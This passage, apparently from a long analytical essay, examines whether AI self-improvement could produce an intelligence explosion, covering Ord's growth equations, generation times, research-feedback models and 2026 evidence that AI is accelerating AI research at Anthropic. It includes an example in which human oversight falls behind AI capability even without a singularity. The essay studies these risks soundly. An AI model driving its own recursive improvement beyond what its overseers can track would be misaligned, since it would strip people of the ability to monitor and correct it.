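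Yudkowsky gave at least twice the probability to what happened, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by about two to one on this evidence. This is a modest gain from one event both thought unlikely. The result also supports his expectation of faster progress, which isn't the same as expecting a jump. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

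### Why a threshold could still lie ahead

Steady progress on one measure can cause a jump in another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Planes kept getting faster, but none had the range for a non-stop crossing until 1919. The first plane to make one flew about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement in planes produced a single jump in the record for crossing speed.

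Small improvements in reliability could produce a jump in what an AI can do. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will almost never finish. At 99.9 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent it finishes 90 per cent of the time, though its success rate on single steps has risen by less than one percentage point. An AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes would improve less abruptly, and many projects can survive a few errors.

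The possibility of a threshold isn't a reason to expect one at any particular point. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that using AI to speed up AI research doesn't create a threshold by itself, because weaker forms of that feedback will come first, as Christiano also says. A sudden change would need another cause, such as an ability that does nothing until its last part is in place. The essay finds two main causes of past jumps: nuclear weapons needed several breakthroughs to work together, and the Wright brothers could leap ahead because few people were working on flight. With so much money now going into AI, neglect could cause a jump only if nearly every company had dismissed the missing idea.

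Some thresholds can be seen in advance. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted the jump that came in 1957. A similar warning in AI would be an ability that improves quickly but remains useless because of one known obstacle, along with evidence that the obstacle will soon be overcome. A model that could already do expert research for an hour but forgot what it had learned each day would be an example if its memory were improving fast.

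The strongest evidence of a past jump would be a single model that landed years ahead of the trend on many unrelated tests, including tests written after its training ended. The lead would have to hold up under a different scale and a different harness, and rivals with similar computing power would have to struggle to match it. If intermediate models kept appearing, as they did between o1 and Astra, the case for a threshold would weaken. The tests must also be hard enough to measure such a large lead. METR's tasks currently aren't, so an AI could cross a threshold in long, independent projects without METR's results showing it.

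## The mathematics of self-improvement

AI capability could grow explosively without a single large jump, as long as each improvement brings the next one sooner. How much sooner determines whether growth stalls, keeps accelerating or tends to infinity in a finite time, and a few short equations give the boundaries between these outcomes.

### Three kinds of growth

Let A be an AI system's ability on some measure, and let Ȧ be the rate at which A rises. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with the equation most recent models share:

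Ȧ = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a gain in A speeds up further gains. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with compound interest. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but A keeps rising. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, so A goes to infinity on a definite date, which is the singularity in the mathematical sense.

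Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation must have stopped describing the world by the date when it reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1960 model of world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That forecast failed, but a hyperbola that holds for only a few years could still describe a thousandfold rise in ability, which is what matters to people living through it.

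### AI researchers in the equation

The value of r has to come from somewhere. Recent models take it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. At λ = 0.75, doubling the staff raises output by 68 per cent instead of 100. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of A falls. In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

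AI changes this because progress itself supplies more researchers. Suppose AI can already do research as well as people can, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the research labour that one unit of computing power provides. A company with computing power C then has L = CA, and the equation becomes:

Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it.

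If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.6, the exponent is 1.15. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles and does 68 per cent more research, but new ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 34 per cent. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 11 per cent. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes just under eleven months, the first ten take about six and a half years, and A reaches infinity after a little more than ten years.

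If λ is lowered to 0.5 and β stays the same, the doubled workforce does only 41 per cent more research. That isn't enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the exponent falls to 0.9. The second doubling takes nearly thirteen months, the first ten together take fourteen years, and the eleventh alone takes two years. The two cases differ only in how well researchers work in parallel, and they would be hard to tell apart over the first couple of years.

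The meaning of r varies across this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, while Li and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for "returns to research effort". The ratio λ/β is 1.25 in the first case above and 0.83 in the second. The exponent and the ratio pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether an explosion follows, but they can't be swapped when calculating its date. Putting the ratio of 1.25 into the first equation would give infinity after about six years instead of ten.

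In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. In the first case, existing technology contributes 1 − β = 0.4 directly, and the loop through AI labour contributes 0.75, for a total of 1.15. The strength of each loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency made the AI only half a per cent more capable at research, the AI labour loop would shrink to 0.375 and the total to 0.775, and growth would slow. Cunningham and colleagues also let these strengths change over time, since a shortage of data, computing power or human judgement could weaken a loop that was strong enough at first.

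They distinguish between two terms that others often merge. A self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of advances compressed into months or less, so the two papers could predict the same curve but disagree about whether an explosion will happen.

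### Faster than exponential, short of infinity

With Ȧ = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this is not true of faster-than-exponential growth in general. His test for a singularity works for any formula that gives Ȧ as a function of A. Each small increase in A takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by Ȧ. Adding up these times for all the increases gives the time until the singularity, and if the total is infinite, there is no singularity.

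Under the rule Ȧ = A log A, A is finite on every date, but its growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from 10, with time in years, A is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. Ord suggests that such a rule might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each then gives A log A. Kurzweil preferred this rule because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

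The range of such rules is narrow. Squaring the logarithm brings back the singularity, and slightly harder ideas could slow growth to below exponential. Still, these rules give good reason to be cautious about extrapolation. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Those figures fit e^(0.05t²), which is finite at any given time, but a reader who assumed the usual equation would conclude that the AI was heading for a singularity.

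### Rounds that take time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately starting to produce further gains, but real self-improvement comes in rounds. Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume climbs in steps. In AI research a round may last months, because somebody has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

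If every round takes the same time, A can't reach infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if each round increases A by A², a rule that gives a singularity in the continuous version. A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough. By Ord's theorem, A has a singularity if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

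The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the improvements have a finite sum, A never exceeds its starting value plus that sum. If the generation times have a finite sum but the improvements do not, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every finite level before then.

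Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord compares two processes that show how counterintuitive the results can be. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, which has gained about 2 after four rounds. The total time for all the rounds is finite, so A reaches infinity after roughly a century.

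A growth curve has a singularity if it reaches infinity in a finite time. That doesn't determine how fast the curve rises before then, so a process without a singularity can be more explosive by any practical standard.

The examples also show why the doubling time, which forecasters usually quote, can mislead. If each round lasts three months and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from three months to less than two weeks within a year and keeps falling toward zero. There is still no singularity, because the generation time stays at three months.

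### Solomonoff's four years

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045. His model, as Ord describes it, starts from Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI then takes over the research that keeps it doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the AI researchers running on them, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after takes six months, then three, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed goes to infinity four years after AI takes over the research.

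The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity doesn't require machine speeds to double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

Both models leave out the harder ideas and rising costs that Thorstad stresses. They also assume that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Suppose instead that each round takes at least three months. The first four doublings still follow Solomonoff's schedule, ending at 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, so it ends at year four, when speed is 32 times its starting level rather than infinite. With four doublings a year after that, speed reaches 512 times its starting level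 at year five and keeps growing sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but ordinary exponential growth.

Three months is a plausible training time for today's methods. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take that long or longer, and they found no direct evidence on how much such delays could slow an intelligence explosion. Companies can partly avoid these delays by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, and by making training more efficient. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for an AI rewriting the software around it. But the quick loops improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so he expects them to stop producing gains while the slow parts stay unchanged.

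Li and colleagues get a similar result without separate rounds. In their version of the research equation, an improvement strengthens the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and an illustrative λ/β of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had improved a hundredfold would reach ten thousand times its starting level 6.4 months later, and a hundred million times after another 6.4 months. The proof doesn't cover a system that also has some instant feedback.

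### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase of faster-than-exponential growth, and it ends when generations can't get any shorter. If each generation still multiplies ability by about the same factor, growth is then exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, ability approaches some upper limit and the curve flattens.

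The equations don't determine where that limit is, and Ord lists several candidates. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. The matter and energy within reach set a lower ceiling on intelligence, and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks set one lower still. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially the kind people never write down. An explosion could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

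Writers often assume that self-improvement stops only at the highest of these limits, and then reason about an AI that is close to omniscient. If it stopped at the limits of neural networks, the AI might far surpass any human researcher and still make mistakes that its opponents could exploit. Two intelligence explosions could also end at different levels of capability, since a later project with a better design could overtake one that had already stalled.

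### Infinity on one measure

An infinity can also result from the choice of measure. Suppose engineers rate a system by how many tasks it completes between mistakes. An error rate of one in a hundred gives a score of about 100, one in ten thousand gives about 10,000, and no errors gives infinity. Measured as a success rate, the same progress runs from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent to 100 per cent, so the step that makes the first score infinite adds only 0.01 percentage points to the second.

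Physicists met this problem with black holes. Schwarzschild's equations of 1916 contained two infinities, one at the edge of a black hole and one at its centre. It took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came from the choice of coordinates, and that no change of coordinates could remove the one at the centre. Ord thinks METR's time horizon may have an infinity like the one at the edge, which comes from the choice of measure. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the sort of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or at having original ideas.

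If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, although before then the quantity may look exponential and its logarithm linear. The lack of an agreed unit for intelligence is therefore a bigger problem for claims that growth is faster than exponential than for claims that it reaches a singularity. The choice of scale still matters to claims of a singularity if the scale has a maximum, as success rate does, or leaves out important skills. Efficiency leaves out such skills, because unlimited computation might not make today's kind of AI good at work that nobody knows how to grade.

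### More researchers or better ones

In the research equation, A measures efficiency. A hundredfold rise in A gives a company a hundred times as many copies of the same AI researcher, but does not make any copy more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that the equation does not model the real intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

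Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the assumption that numbers can replace talent. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. (If an AI gets better at a task it could already do, this counts as efficiency, which is not how most people use the word.)

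Gains from efficiency alone are limited by what economists call weak links, the tasks that hold back the whole process. If 90 per cent of tasks are automated and no task can stand in for another, even unlimited computing power makes research at most ten times as fast. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is a hundred times. Only greater capability can raise these limits.

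Greater capability alone also can't keep progress from slowing, because computing power limits how much work the AI can do. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 9,000 more, its total research can't exceed the work of 10,000 people, however many kinds of task the AI learns to do. Learning new tasks only spreads the same computing power more thinly. Since new ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows.

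An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

Efficiency: λη/β

Capability: λμ/((1−σ)β)

A 1 per cent rise in the level of technology makes computing power η per cent more productive and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. The case of λ = 0.75 and β = 0.6 was explosive in the simple model. With η at 1 and σ at 0.5, the efficiency ratio is still 1.25, but if μ is 0.3, the capability ratio is only 0.75 and progress eventually slows. Raising μ to 0.5 lifts the capability ratio to 1.25 and makes progress explosive again. Raising η instead would not prevent the slowdown, because the long-run outcome depends on the smaller ratio.

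I find this more convincing than the single equation because it explains how a company could have millions of AI workers and still be waiting for a few people. Tadepalli acknowledges that it also has gaps. The computing power in the model only runs AI researchers, although real laboratories also need a lot of it for experiments. The model would count an AI that chose research directions better than any human as merely efficient, so it leaves out one way an explosion might start. Because some tasks always remain for people, it can't describe what would happen once AI did all the research.

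### What the equations leave open

None of these models includes a competitor. If Solomonoff's project had one that followed the same path six months behind, and neither learned from the other, the result would depend on whether the generation time had a floor. Without a floor, the leader reaches infinite speed at year four, when the competitor is only eight times as fast as at the start. With a three-month floor, the leader at year four is 32 times as fast as at the start and the competitor 8 times, a ratio of four to one. A year later the multiples are 512 and 128, so the ratio is unchanged.

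Once both projects reach the minimum doubling time, a six-month lead amounts to as many doublings as fit into six months. That is two doublings if each takes three months, but 26 if each takes a week, which puts the leader 67 million times ahead. The case for a single winner therefore depends much more on how short the doubling time can get than on whether the curve has a singularity. It also depends on the ceiling. If both projects eventually reach the same one, the competitor catches up six months after the leader stops, unless the leader has used that time to prevent it.

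The mathematics also doesn't show whether people could keep control. Li and colleagues give an example in which a company moves a growing share of its AI workforce from making AI more capable to overseeing it. The share approaches 100 per cent, which turns an explosion into exponential growth. Oversight still falls further behind, because ideas for better oversight get harder to find much faster than ideas for making AI more capable. The numbers are invented, and the ratio of oversight to capability is a crude measure of safety, but the example refutes the idea that preventing a singularity would by itself keep AI under control.

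Even someone who knew every parameter might not be able to predict when the explosion would come. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, in a model without delays. If each improvement raises ability by 1 per cent, the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each one doubles ability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. Large steps also shorten the warning, even for an observer who knows the starting pace and what an acceleration would look like, which is much more than a real observer would know. When the steps are small, this observer can tell the acceleration from steady growth after about 6.6 months, with ten months left on average. When each step is a doubling, it takes more than 17 months, with less than two left.

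Measurements can't settle whether there will be a singularity either. Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the process, while any record covers only part of it, and returns that are strong or weak today could change later. A measured exponent above 1 is evidence that growth will accelerate for a while, but estimates are rough, and a modest change in λ was enough to put the two research cases above on opposite sides of that threshold. Ord suggests that leading AI companies report their generation times, especially for training new models. A company could measure these in days, without an agreed unit of intelligence, and a steady fall could mean that the phase of faster-than-exponential growth had begun.

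## How strong the self-improvement loop is now

Self-sustaining acceleration requires a feedback loop with a strength above 1. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their model and estimated that the loop's strength was below 1 but probably rising. Two months later, an outside review found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. These findings conflict less than they appear to.

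### Once around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to get the loop's strength:

Return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × capability response

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to train a model of the same ability. By one estimate, efficiency triples every year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

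The capability response is the number of ECI points that better algorithms add. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, so a 1 per cent rise adds 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1 per cent, which is about 15 per cent for each full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

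They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen gains of 9 per cent multiply to about four. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to another of about 0.6 per cent, then to one of about a third of a per cent, and later improvements continue to shrink towards zero.

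### How easily the answer changes

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is only 4 per cent per point. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Even an accurate survey would overstate the gain in research, because research needs computing power as well as people's work.

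The average may also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Uncertainty about the return to research is enough by itself to reverse the result. The estimate of threefold yearly progress covers only the first stage of training, and estimates for the whole process run from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its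 research computing power used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing tenfold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold is about 32 per cent.

The capability response rests on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company that stopped adding chips would gain much less from its discoveries than the figure of 6.5 implies.

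### Skills that feed the loop

To speed up AI research, an AI needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Many of these are easy to practise because a computer can check the result, for example by measuring whether a new program makes training faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while AI improved only slowly at tasks such as managing a hospital.

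AI might improve faster in some fields than in others because of differences in the available data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate huge numbers of mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. It can't do the same for work that takes months to show results or that experts judge differently, so progress there may depend on methods that learn more from less data.

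A narrow acceleration could also stop early, once the parts of training that AI can't improve account for most of the cost. Some programs also have a fixed limit, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops early a growth spurt. They describe how a spurt could spread if a narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores found a way for models to keep learning after their release.

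### Naam's much larger gap

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, that implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 today, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 0.6.

Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. Naam would expect roughly four hours, 16 times as long, from the benchmark score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from that summer. Some of the gap may arise because researchers give better models vaguer problems.

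These records measure what AI can do alone, while the survey behind the 9 per cent figure counts all the help it gives. A model that needs one correction in the middle of a four-hour task fails the test of autonomy but may still save its user most of the four hours. That saving contributes to the strength of the loop today, but the need for correction would matter more in a future loop without people.

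A second method in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much such estimates can differ. If a company spends its research budget well, the share it spends on running AI indicates how much AI labour contributes. Older estimates suggest that a one-point gain in ECI is worth the same as having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. If running AI takes a tenth of the budget, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to total research effort, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. If it takes a third, a point adds 5 to 10 per cent, which is close to the survey estimate.

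The tenth and the third are only illustrations, because no AI company publishes the real share. OpenAI's 100-fold rise suggests that the share can change a lot in half a year, so an estimate near Naam's and one near 0.6 could both be right at different times.

### Research without people, and without more chips

In the 2025 Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a later stage, when AI does all the research. They compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it, and concluded that the feedback from AI researchers could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that a software explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year,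 and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years into one.

These estimates are consistent with a loop that is too weak now. In the spending method, if AI labour supplied all research effort, each ECI point would be worth the full 15 to 30 per cent, which is at or above the threshold. But research also requires experiments, which need chips as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products.

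In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power at leading AI companies. By their estimates, extra labour can replace computing power fairly well if small experiments teach researchers enough, but it hardly helps if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

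A METR experiment in July 2026 gives a small example of what happens when AI labour is plentiful. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. In a single run, the agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, found similar limits elsewhere, with more parallel agents solving many problems faster but adding little on the hardest ones.

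The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AIs as researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his calculation that an AI researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person, because it works ten times as fast and never stops. He expects AI to master AI research the way it mastered contest programming, through thousands of rounds of practice on problems with checkable answers. AI may well learn to improve a training program this way. It is less likely to learn when to use a month of a company's computing power on one large experiment, since there are few such experiments to practise on.

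### What the companies report

Anthropic reported that AI systems "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent five months earlier. Chan and colleagues describe "led" work as work that the systems complete with only high-level supervision. Claude also worked alongside people on most of the rest. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart of these figures shows no task that Claude completed autonomously. The figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

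The share of the work that Claude does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, are also a poor guide to research speed. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader noted that if engineers spend half their time on other work that they can't skip, even instant coding can only double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers have changed what they do, and some of the extra code may be worth less than the old.

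Anthropic's safety policy uses a more relevant threshold, which is whether AI has helped to double the pace at which the company's models improve. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

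On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier it had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since the policy covers expected as well as past progress. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

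### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's data on its released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. By Anthropic's version of ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

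The unreleased models make a large difference. Epoch AI's public index has risen at a nearly steady rate since late 2024, so a forecaster with only public data would have missed most of this change. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the estimate at about 1.7 times without the newest internal models.

METR's estimate is still uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two warnings from METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found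 most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The review also shows that staff surveys are a poor guide to the company's overall pace. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but the models improved only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and the comparison is another reason to doubt the fourfold gain in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

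The 80 per cent figure can also be challenged. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both raises it by 100 per cent. By this calculation, AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

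If investors pay for the extra chips, the chips are an outside input, and the acceleration is less self-sustaining than it looks. If the company buys them with revenue from AI, they are part of a wider loop. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in one version of their model. They expect it to be slower and have not yet estimated its strength.

### A doubling is not yet an explosion

If the loop's strength stays at 0.5, each improvement that people and new chips bring eventually yields two, counting itself. As long as those outside inputs grow steadily, AI ends up improving twice as fast as it would without the loop, but doesn't keep accelerating. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with the estimate of about 0.6 and doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1.

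The doubling could also be temporary. If AI made every researcher twice as productive but then got no better at research, the company would progress faster only until new ideas became hard enough to find to cancel the gain. A year of data isn't enough to distinguish this from a lasting doubling or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study or see the unredacted report. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

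The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who look at spending, are more cautious. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding and METR's are consistent if companies are paying for the faster pace with much larger budgets. The acceleration would then last only as long as the budgets kept growing.

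### What researchers expect

In a 2025 study, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). This doesn't show how likely they think an explosion is, because an expert who gives it a 5 per cent chance and one who gives it 90 per cent can both agree that it "could" happen.

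The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has a similar limit. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, one company could run the equivalent of millions of them. But Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or tasks that resist automation could each prevent it. Scientists at rival AI companies share outsiders' concern, though people at those companies also have reasons to believe that their products are about to become enormously important.

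Numerical forecasts were lower, at least until recently. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Developments since then have been closer to the higher forecasts. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

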